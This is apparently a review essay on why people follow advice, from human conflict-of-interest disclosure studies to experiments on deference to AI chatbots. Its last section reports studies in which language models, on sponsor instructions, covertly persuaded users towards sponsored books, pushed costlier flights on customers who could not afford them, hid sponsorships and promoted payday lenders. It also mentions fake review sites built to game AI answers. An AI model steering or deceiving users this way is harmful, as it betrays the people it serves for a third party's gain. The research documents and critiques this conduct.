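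Evidence from medicine is mixed too. Deck and Tracy cite a study which found that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for generic as well as branded drugs, which suggests the law did more than stop doctors from favouring the brands of companies that paid them. In another study they cite, telling patients about their doctors' financial ties made patients more aware of those ties, but didn't affect whether they kept their appointments or how much they said they trusted their doctors.

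### Why people comply with advice they distrust

Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. Sah and colleagues studied this in six experiments with the two lotteries. Each lottery was a die roll, with a different small prize for each number. In the first experiment, lottery A's prizes included $30 in vouchers, while lottery B's included only $15. The other prizes were snacks and drinks.

In the usual version, the adviser met the stranger, handed over a sheet with a description of the prizes and a written recommendation, and watched the stranger choose. Advisers in the disclosure group had to write that they would get a roll of their own if the stranger chose B and nothing if the stranger chose A. In the first five experiments, the sheet gave the strangers all the information the advisers had, so the strangers could see that B was worse.

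The table gives the percentage who took the worse lottery among those whose adviser recommended it.

| Experiment and situation | No disclosure | Adviser disclosed | Researchers disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard prizes | 53% | 81% | – |
| 2. Larger prizes | 36% | 82% | – |
| 3. Different sources of disclosure | – | 84% | 52% |
| 4. Adviser knew about the researchers' disclosure | – | 92% | 72% |
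| 4. Adviser did not know about it | – | – | 47% |
| 5. Choice made in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% | – |
| 5. Same people, after a private chance to change | 28% | 50% | – |
| 5. Choice made in private | 15% | 59% | – |
| 6. Adviser knew about a hidden prize | 64% | 87% | – |

People who received a disclosure followed the bad advice more often, although they trusted it less. In the first experiment, they agreed less strongly that the adviser had put their interests first (down from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale). They also had a stronger wish to help the adviser (up from 3.03 to 3.44) and felt more uncomfortable turning the advice down (up from 2.57 to 3.14). They were less pleased with their choice.

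Disclosing a conflict of interest can put pressure on clients to follow the advice, which Sah and colleagues call the panhandler effect. An adviser who says "I get a prize if you choose B" means it as a warning, but it can sound like a request for a favour, which is hard to refuse in person. Insinuation anxiety, the fear of signalling distrust, could also lead clients to comply. A client can turn down advice for many innocent reasons, but after a disclosure, a refusal may look like an accusation that the adviser was only after the money.

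Either kind of pressure should weaken when the adviser can't see the client's reaction, or doesn't know that the client knows about the conflict. This happened in experiments 3 to 5. Researchers could separate the two by having advisers disclose a bonus they had already received and would keep whatever the client chose. Following the advice would then no longer do the adviser a favour, but refusing it could still suggest distrust.

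Generosity is a more serious alternative explanation. Counting only the vouchers, choosing B in the first experiment cost people $2.50 on average and gave the adviser a roll worth $5. In the second, it cost $5 and gave the adviser $12.50. Some people might willingly make that trade once they know about it. Sah and colleagues reply that people who learned of the conflict from the researchers could help the adviser just as much, yet did so less often. They also point out that people who complied after a disclosure didn't seem to enjoy helping.

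Social pressure matters, but it probably doesn't explain everything. In the fifth experiment, disclosure raised compliance by 60 percentage points when people chose in front of the adviser and by 44 points when they chose in private, so privacy removed only about a quarter of the effect. The rest may have come from generosity, or from lingering pressure, because the adviser would find out the choice a few days later, when a $5 voucher either arrived or didn't.

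A chance to reconsider helped more. Of the people who chose the worse lottery in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict of interest, 43% switched after the adviser left, compared with none of those who chose it without a disclosure. Sah and colleagues recommend that someone other than the adviser make the disclosure, that clients decide away from the adviser, and that clients have an easy, impersonal way to say no.

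The stakes in all these experiments were low, and few people would accept an unnecessary operation to spare a surgeon's feelings. But larger prizes didn't reduce compliance after disclosure, and a patient who has known a surgeon for years may feel more pressure to comply than a participant advised by a stranger.

### What disclosure costs an honest adviser

In the lottery experiments, conflicted advisers usually gave bad advice, so people were right to trust them less. Sah and Feiler studied how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advisers whose advice is good. Participants read a financial adviser's recommendation and then chose between two investment portfolios, which were really lotteries worth $17 and $13 on average. Some also read that the adviser would receive a $10 bonus if they chose a particular portfolio. Afterwards, participants said whether they wanted a different adviser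 next time.

| Adviser recommended | Adviser's bonus was for | Wanted a new adviser, no disclosure | Wanted a new adviser, after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better portfolio (first experiment) | Better portfolio | 14% | 33% |
| Better portfolio, with a disclosure worded as voluntary | Better portfolio | 27% | 50% |
| Worse portfolio | Worse portfolio | 32% | 56% |
| Better portfolio (fourth experiment) | Worse portfolio | 19% | 20% |

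Advisers lost clients by disclosing a bonus even when they had recommended the better portfolio. In the first experiment, this happened whether or not participants had enough information to see that the advice was good. In a second experiment, participants expected less generosity from an adviser who had disclosed a bonus, even though the adviser had just given them good advice. They could take a guaranteed sum or accept whatever share of $10 the adviser had decided to give them. After a disclosure, they preferred the adviser's decision only once the guaranteed sum fell to $3.13 on average, compared with $3.69 without a disclosure.

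Sah and Feiler explain this as a judgment about character. People wonder what sort of adviser would have a conflict of interest, and underestimate how often the job creates one. They report that the penalty shrinks when clients learn that the conflict was outside the adviser's control.

But a client who thinks ahead has some reason to want a new adviser. An honest adviser and a self-serving one would both have recommended the portfolio that paid the bonus, so the client can infer little from the good recommendation about what the adviser will do when the bonus is for something worse. Rejecting the good advice itself is more clearly a mistake. Among participants in the first experiment who had full information, 13% chose the worse portfolio after a disclosure, compared with 4% without one.

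In the last row of the table, where the bonus was for the worse portfolio and the adviser recommended the better one, disclosure didn't drive clients away. Sah and Feiler think two effects cancelled out, because the disclosure revealed both that the adviser had a conflict of interest and that the adviser had given up the bonus. They describe an emergency doctor treating a teenage girl after a minor car accident. Her father demanded a neck scan and threatened to complain if he didn't get one. The doctor thought the scan would do more harm than good, and eventually disclosed that he would be paid more for doing it, which gave the father a good reason to believe him.

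A visible sacrifice is good evidence of honesty only if the adviser gives up about as much as they could gain by cheating. An adviser could openly turn down a few small commissions to earn the client's trust, then use that trust to collect a large one. Sah and Feiler didn't test this strategy, but in the worked example it would make the client even more inclined to treat the bad recommendation as bad luck.

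### When a second opinion helps

In Robertson's experiments, people's decisions improved most when they had access to a second adviser with no stake in the decision. Disclosing the first adviser's conflict of interest also helped when an unbiased adviser was available, presumably because it helped people decide whom to believe. Without an unbiased adviser, disclosure could be harmful when the conflicted adviser knew much more than they did.

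However, people don't reliably seek such help. Robertson found that people were poor judges of when they needed unbiased advice, and suggested that governments might have to subsidise or require second opinions. In the worked example, the client would have little reason to pay for one, because she is doing well and doesn't know which of the ten recommendations to check.

Sah and Loewenstein found in four experiments that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available. Advisers may feel less responsible for someone who has another source of help. They may also take the second opinion as a sign of distrust and start to treat the relationship as purely commercial.

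Suppose a house is worth 100 and an adviser with a conflict of interest values it at 120. A client who relies on that valuation overestimates the house's value by 20. If she averages it with an honest valuation of 100, she overestimates by only 10. But if the first adviser learns about the second opinion and raises the valuation to 140, the average is 120 and she overestimates by 20 again. The second opinion hasn't helped her, and if she paid for it, she is worse off than without it.

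How the first adviser reacts depends on how good the second opinion is. In Sah and Loewenstein's first two experiments, the second adviser was unbiased but knew less than the first, so the first had an excuse to exaggerate and little fear of exposure. When the researchers later varied the second adviser's expertise, first advisers gave more biased advice if they knew the second opinion was poor, and less biased advice if it was good and easy to get. Their advice was also less biased when they could lose future business.

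A client who can cheaply consult an expert should therefore tell her first adviser so before asking for a recommendation. If her only other source is a well-meaning friend who knows little about the subject, she would do better to consult the friend without telling the adviser.

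## How readily people follow advice from AI systems

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether people act on a chatbot's advice. The trial involved 2,302 people representative of the UK population. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

Participants in the main groups spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was among the most popular at the time. A control group discussed hobbies and interests with it. The researchers told participants that the advice came from a language model and to treat it with caution. Two to three weeks later, about 95% came back and reported whether they had followed the advice.

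Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received its suggestions about hobbies. The 16-point gap is therefore between two kinds of advice from the same chatbot. To measure how much the advice changed what people did, the researchers would have needed a group with similar problems who received no advice.

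For some participants, the model also had their demographic details, questionnaire answers and background on the problem. This raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues think the model probably used the information to give more practical advice, which would mean that more people followed the advice because it was better.

Higher stakes made little difference to whether people followed advice. The researchers used AI graders to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. More than 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes, and the decline as stakes rose was small enough to be due to chance. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. But participants chose their own problems, and someone with a serious problem has more reason both to act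 and to be careful.

Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over chatting about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice about their problem reported feeling better, but so did people who had followed advice about hobbies.

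The trial has two limitations as a test of deference. First, participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have misremembered it or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They also steered the conversation, so someone already planning to exercise more could ask for help with that and later report having followed the advice. Second, the advice was rarely harmful. The researchers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter replaced these before participants saw them. People who follow any advice would therefore have behaved much like people who follow only good advice.

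### When the AI is usually wrong

To study bad advice, researchers need questions that an AI system gets wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked about small visual details from films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the internet seldom mentions such details, and the language model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

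In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six of these questions each. Participants could always decline by saying "I don't know" or leaving a blank, and only some had access to the AI's answers. In the last three experiments, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for declining. The table shows the percentages of questions that participants declined and answered correctly.

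| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Live AI, on request | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b. Recorded AI answers, on request | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2. Participants also rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2. Same | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3. Reminder of payment with every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
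| 3. Same | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4. AI answer appeared automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4. Same | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI almost stopped admitting that they didn't know. They also got fewer answers right, so some of them must have given up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed.

Payment helped a little. In the third experiment, it reduced the number of times people asked the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six on average, and they answered more questions correctly. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without the AI, which lost them more money. Paid participants without the AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, for a loss of 3 cents over six questions. Those with the AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, for a loss of 36 cents.

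Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But participants had little way of knowing it was unreliable. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile for anyone more than 50% sure. In the second experiment, paid participants rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average with the AI and 38 without it. For people who were 74% sure, answering made sense given what they believed. Their mistake was to trust the AI so much, and the experiments don't show that they would have followed it if they had known its record.

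The researchers also chose the questions to produce AI errors. They tried three more capable models, including GPT-5.5, which often answered the same questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one. People have good reason to say "I don't know" less often when they use an AI system that is usually right. Nobody has yet tested whether they would stop saying it as completely as the participants in this study did.

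### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that people could solve for themselves, whereas a participant who has forgotten the colour of a football kit can't work it out. They adapted the puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

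Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a task but keep thinking critically, as when they use a calculator.

In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles, and about two thirds of them could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

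The 79.8% figure overstates how often the assistant misled people, because many would have given the same wrong answer without it. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. If they solved 45.8% of the puzzles on which they didn't consult it, they must have solved about 19% of those on which they did and it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about 27 for every 100 times they received it. The true reduction may be smaller if people tended to ask about the puzzles they found hardest.

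These losses were smaller than the gains from right answers. Averaged across the two kinds of puzzle, people with access to the assistant solved about 51%, compared with 46% for people without it. The assistant was right half the time, slightly more often than people working alone, so relying on it did not reduce their accuracy overall. But people with access were more confident in their answers (77% versus 65%), and those who received more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

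Shaw and Nave classify people by the outcome. Anyone who consulted the assistant and followed a wrong answer is counted as having surrendered, and anyone who overrode it and solved the puzzle as having offloaded. Across all the experiments, when people consulted an assistant that was wrong, 73% of cases counted as surrender. But some of these people may have thought about the answer and found it convincing, as people do when they reach the same wrong answer alone. The researchers could not tell them apart from people who copied it without thinking.

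In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%), so they became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Because the same participants received both payment and feedback, we can't say which mattered more. Feedback would have shown people that the assistant made mistakes, and payment alone had only a modest effect in the film experiments.

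Skill at the task also helps people reject wrong advice. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence followed fewer of the assistant's wrong answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 expert quiz players who competed alongside AI systems and decided 1,440 times whether to adopt an AI suggestion. They measured overreliance on misleading suggestions at 1.7% and underreliance on correct ones at 3.9%. These players knew the subject well and wanted to win, which made them much harder to mislead than people trying to remember a detail from a film.

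### Moving part of the way

People may also follow AI advice less completely when they have already made a plan and can change part of it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 investment products. All had workplace pensions whose value depended on investment performance, so the task was similar to a decision they already faced. They also received a bonus based on their portfolio's simulated performance.

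After choosing a portfolio, participants saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise their choice. The aggressive recommendation put 60% of the money in high-risk products, and the cautious one put 20%. Two OpenAI models had produced the recommendations from the same information, but participants knew only that the advice came from an AI system. Half the participants also saw a short rationale.

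After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants revised their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards it. To measure how far they moved, Choi and colleagues extended the weight of advice to portfolios. They divided the part of each revision that went towards the recommendation by the distance between the person's first portfolio and the recommended one. The weight averaged 0.51 among people who revised and 0.41 among all participants. The figure for all participants is close to the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found when they pooled earlier studies of advice.

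Some people might have changed their portfolios on a second look even without advice. Choi and colleagues accounted for this by assigning the recommendations at random. People who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up with 13.7 percentage points more of their money in high-risk products than people who saw the cautious one, about a third of the 40-point difference between the recommendations. Across all 11 products, about 37% of the difference between the recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points.

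The rationale had no detectable effect. The figure was 32% without a rationale and 41% with one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out an important effect. Its results are compatible with a rationale adding around 20 percentage points or slightly weakening the advice's effect.

Overconfidence may have kept some people from following the advice. After making their decision, 27% of participants claimed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true for only 3%. Those who were mistaken moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. (These percentages are lower than the weight of advice because they also count changes that had nothing to do with the recommendation.) However, some people may have rejected the advice first and then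 justified their decision by overrating their own portfolio.

It is hard to say whether people moved too much or too little, because the best portfolio depends on how much risk a person wants to take. The two recommendations led to no detectable difference in return relative to risk, but people with similar plans took more or less risk depending on which model advised them.

Participants in the film experiments seem to have deferred much more, but they couldn't move part of the way towards an answer and hadn't already committed to one. As with human advice, these differences could explain much of the contrast.

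### Choosing an adviser who agrees

In the experiment with the Expert and the Charlatan, most people picked the adviser who agreed with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) examined whether people want an AI adviser to share their decisions or their reasons in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They gave 121 people in the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work.

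Each dilemma set two values against each other, and the researchers assumed that people would favour the option that matched the value they had rated higher. For example, someone who cared more about kindness than achievement should favour the party. Participants then read replies from three AI advisers and chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

| Adviser | Recommended the option that the person's values favoured? | Appealed to the value the person rated higher? | Share of choices |
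|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision and reasons | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Same decision, different reasons | Yes | No | 29% |
| Different decision, same reasons | No | Yes | 40% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people preferred an adviser who shared their reasons but not their decision. They suggest that people may want to hear an alternative that still respects their values.

A simpler explanation for the figures is that people cared only about which option an adviser recommended. Two advisers recommended the favoured option and one recommended the other. If people wanted the other option 40% of the time, they would have chosen the one adviser who recommended it 40% of the time and split the remaining 60% about equally between the other two, which is almost exactly what happened. Only the first two rows compare different reasons for the same decision, and there the reasons made no detectable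 difference.

This explanation is plausible because the researchers inferred people's preferred options from the questionnaire instead of asking directly. A kind person may still think preparing for work is the right choice on a particular evening. Adding a fourth adviser, who recommended the other option for different reasons, would show whether people cared about the reasons.

The experiment also measured which adviser people would choose, not whether they would follow its advice. In a later part, participants could refuse all three advisers. They refused all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted about a task, but in 38% when it would act for them on the same task. People who readily ask an AI system for advice may still want to make the final decision themselves.

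### From algorithm aversion to algorithm appreciation

Earlier studies conflict on whether people accept advice from machines. As Shaw and Nave recount, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people often stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which became known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite pattern, algorithm appreciation, in which people often preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's. Choi and colleagues cite other work in which people were more willing to use an algorithm if they kept some control over the final decision.

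Luettgau and colleagues found no sign of algorithm aversion in the UK trial, and suggest that people may see conversational systems as experienced and credible. But algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation both describe how people treat algorithms compared with human advisers, and the UK trial and the film, puzzle and pension experiments did not make that comparison. The footbridge experiment did, and people followed identical advice about as readily from ChatGPT as from a moral adviser.

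### Which mechanisms carry over to machines

People's willingness to follow a machine's advice helps narrow down why they follow advice at all. A chatbot has no feelings to hurt and may be unable to take the blame. If people follow its advice anyway, neither concern for the adviser's feelings nor the chance to shift blame can be necessary.

People still infer the quality of advice from the adviser's competence when the adviser is an AI system. Choi and colleagues point out that such a system lacks the credentials, experience and accountability of a human adviser. Users therefore have to judge its competence by other signs, such as its past answers or how fluently it writes.

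Willingness to answer a question is a useful sign that a person knows the answer, but it can be misleading with machines. Suppose a friend knows the answers to half of someone's questions about films. When she doesn't know, she says so four times out of five and otherwise guesses wrongly. She therefore answers 50% of the questions correctly and 10% incorrectly, so when she does answer, she is right 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%, of the time. A chatbot that can correctly answer the same half but always gives an answer is right only 50% of the time. Anyone who interprets its willingness to answer as they would the friend's will trust it too much. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants may have made this mistake, since language models rarely respond with "I don't know."

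The evidence that people follow AI advice to save effort is mixed, although saving effort should matter at least as much with machines as with people, because asking a machine takes only a moment. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the assistant less. In the second, a 30-second limit on each puzzle didn't make people consult it more or follow its wrong answers more often. But Shaw and Nave's combined analysis of the three experiments suggests that people under time pressure were less likely to override a wrong answer and solve the puzzle themselves.

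A chatbot can also end a difficult decision by giving a definite answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to commit when an answer is available, but they didn't test this. In the UK trial, people who had just received advice on a personal problem felt worse than people who had discussed hobbies, so they showed no obvious relief. This is weak evidence, since talking about a problem may be unpleasant even if the advice helps.

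The desire to share blame can't explain much of the deference in the film and puzzle experiments, because participants had no boss or client to answer to. It could matter more at work, but an employee who might be blamed for failing to check the AI system's advice would also have a reason to follow it less. None of these experiments varied whether other people would judge the decision.

AI advice clearly makes people more confident in their answers, but there is less evidence that it makes them more willing to take risks. Choi and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely the pension participants followed the aggressive and cautious recommendations, after allowing for how far they started from each. If the advice had made them more willing to take risks, they should have moved further towards the aggressive recommendation.

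People should feel less social pressure to follow advice from a chatbot than from a person, because they can't insult it by refusing or do it a favour by accepting. But they may still respond to a chatbot's manner as they would to a person's. In an exploratory analysis of the UK trial, participants were more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot had flattered them more. However, the researchers didn't control how much it flattered each person, and people who were already keen to act may have prompted more praise.

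Researchers could test for social pressure by giving people the same recommendation from three advisers described to them as equally accurate: a person who will learn their decision, a person who won't, and an AI system. If people follow the first person more often than the other two advisers, they are probably responding to social pressure. If they follow the AI system as often as the first person, and more often than the second, they may be treating it as if it could take offence.

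## AI recommendations that serve someone else

The wrong answers in the film and puzzle experiments benefited nobody, but advice can also be biased because somebody gains from it. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant for a flight to Mumbai, and it recommends one that costs twice as much as another with a similar schedule. The recommendation could read the same whether an airline paid for it, the company that developed the assistant earns more if she books through its own travel service, or the model acquired a preference for well-known airlines in training without anybody intending it.

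A sponsor's interest usually affects recommendations through the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user normally can't see. The company running the assistant can use these instructions to ask the model to favour certain sellers. A developer can do the same for its own products, and can also shape the model itself by choosing which answers to reward in training. A model can also acquire preferences from the text it learned from, or as a side effect of those rewards.

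Sellers can also influence an assistant without its operator's help by planting content on the web. Many assistants search the web and base their answers on what they find, so a seller might set up a dozen review sites that all praise the same product. One seller's opinion then looks like agreement between independent sources. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI company Anthropic banned customers from using its Claude models to build such networks. The ban suggests that Anthropic takes the practice seriously, but it doesn't show how often the practice works, and sellers can still build the sites with other tools.

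### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far a chatbot could steer people towards sponsored products. The researchers asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to participants to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

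Some participants used an ordinary search page, which put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The rest chatted with one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b), which searched the catalogue and showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. In one version of the chat, the model presented every book with its original description. In another, it was told to persuade participants to choose the sponsored book. A labelled version of the persuasive chat added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label beside each of them. In a hidden version, the model was told to persuade participants without letting them notice.

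Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1. Afterwards, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
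| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion with hidden intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Listing the sponsored book first in the chat raised this only to 26.8%, which was not reliably higher than the figure for search. Persuasion added another 34 points, which means it would have won over nearly half of the people who chose an unsponsored book after seeing neutral descriptions. The five models were about equally effective.

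Listing a book first had only a small effect on what people chose, so they didn't simply take whatever the chatbot put in front of them. Active persuasion accounted for most of its influence. But this result is a poor test of whether people follow advice because it is advice, since a chatbot that presents five books in neutral words has hardly recommended one over the others. The persuasive chatbot both recommended a book and gave reasons to choose it, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the recommendation alone would have achieved. A version in which the chatbot named the book it would choose, without explanation, would separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the reasons. In the footbridge experiment, a bare recommendation worked as well as one with an argument, but readers choosing a book may have more to learn from an adviser's reasons.

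The models' reasons were rarely outright lies. Salvi and colleagues found that the persuasive chatbot used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for unsponsored ones. It was also 65 points more likely to connect a sponsored book to the reader's tastes, and 43 points more likely to make claims about its reception that the catalogue couldn't confirm. Claims that the catalogue contradicted were only 3 points more common. Unsponsored books were 55 points more likely to come with caveats or warnings, and their descriptions were 67 words shorter on average.

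Making the other books less appealing may have mattered more than praising the sponsored book. Participants chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the chatbot attached more caveats to the other books or described them more flatly. However, the researchers did not control when the models used these tactics, so something else about those conversations may explain the link. Superlatives were too common for the researchers to tell whether they helped.

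### Labels and hidden intent

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and "Sponsored" labels, but the margin of error was about seven points, so the true effect could be zero or a reduction of about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would cancel only about a third of the 34 points that persuasion added. The labelled version also ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups may have differed a little for other reasons.

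The labels didn't make people more likely to follow the chatbot's recommendations, whereas disclosure by a human adviser sometimes does. But more than half of the participants who saw labels still chose a sponsored book, although they had less reason than the others to believe that the chatbot was praising books on merit. This is some evidence that people follow advice even when they know the adviser has an interest in it, but it isn't decisive, because a sponsored book can also be good and a label doesn't show which of the chatbot's claims to disbelieve. Some models also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

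The labelled group's detection score of 35.1% is surprisingly low for people who were shown labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have connected the labels with bias in the chatbot's advice. If so, many of those who scored zero may have seen the labels but thought that openly promoting a book didn't count as bias.

Without labels, only 22.3% of participants who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although those who did identified the promoted books 80.1% of the time. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, 14.6% reported bias. The published scores imply that about 10% reported bias even when the chatbot used only neutral descriptions. Compared with that neutral chatbot, the persuasive one raised reports of bias by about 12 percentage points and sponsored choices by 34. When it hid its intent, the increases were about 5 and 14 points.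 Both increases were about 60% smaller, which suggests that people noticed the chatbot less mainly because it persuaded less. The transcripts support this, since the difference in length between descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books fell from 67 words to 29.

It is less clear that the persuasion harmed anyone. In every version, 30% to 39% of participants kept their book instead of taking the dollar, and the differences between versions could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created real conviction. But the rates would also be similar if the chatbot had moved people between books they liked about equally, which is plausible because all five matched their request. Most participants preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue where the average price was $7.40, so many of them can't have cared much which book they chose.

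Learning about the sponsorship changed few decisions. The five-point fall was roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. The researchers note that the results may not apply to more expensive purchases, or to people who use the same assistant for months. People might resist more if the sponsored product were plainly worse, but an advertiser that promoted books only to readers likely to enjoy them might do even better than one whose books were promoted at random.

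### When the sponsored option costs more

In the book experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a gentler request that would cost the user money if the model followed it. The study used 23 models from seven families as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt asked the model to prioritize a few sponsoring airlines but left the decision to the model. A simulated customer then asked for a flight, and the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and another at about half the price.

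Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the leading models, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The researchers reworded the system prompt twice and found no significant change.

To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and the site's commission. They summarised each model's behaviour with a formula that can be written as

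log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = a − b × (extra price / customer's wealth) + c × commission in dollars

Log-odds rescale a probability so that 0 means 50%. Here, a is the model's general leaning towards the sponsored flight, b is its sensitivity to the customer's cost and c is its sensitivity to the company's gain. An extra $750, for example, is one and a half times the wealth of a customer with $500, but less than 0.4% of the wealth of one with $200,000.

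Most models responded to the customer's cost, but less consistently to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when repeating the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often the model recommended the sponsored flight by at most seven percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80. The human advisers described earlier are more tempted by a larger commission, but this model seems to have followed the request to favour sponsors, whatever they paid, unless the customer obviously couldn't afford the flight.

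In Wu and colleagues' study, the models recommended the expensive flight 21% of the time on average, even when customers had only enough money for the cheaper one.

In another test, the customer asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time, and described the alternative more favourably than the requested flight in about 95% of cases. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described it more favourably. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But when models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. For Claude 4.5 Opus the figure was 98%, although it was among the models that favoured sponsors least. The researchers note that American regulators may treat undisclosed sponsorship as deceptive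 advertising.

The most worrying results concern harmful products. When the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended it in 71% of cases. Maier and colleagues described a user in financial distress to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. All 200 replies promoted a payday lender, as did 958 of 1,000 replies from ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers counted any reply that named a lender, even to warn against it, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings were rare.

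Exact rates from these tests deserve some caution. Both teams used another AI model to classify most of the replies. When Maier and colleagues had different models classify the same 1,000 replies from the ten open-weight models, the share classified as recommending the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%. Wu and colleagues also give inconsistent figures in places. For example, the rate at which Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned sponsored alternatives to poorer customers is 28% in their text but 56% or more in their table. The general finding is more secure, because Maier and colleagues reproduced it on mostly different models.

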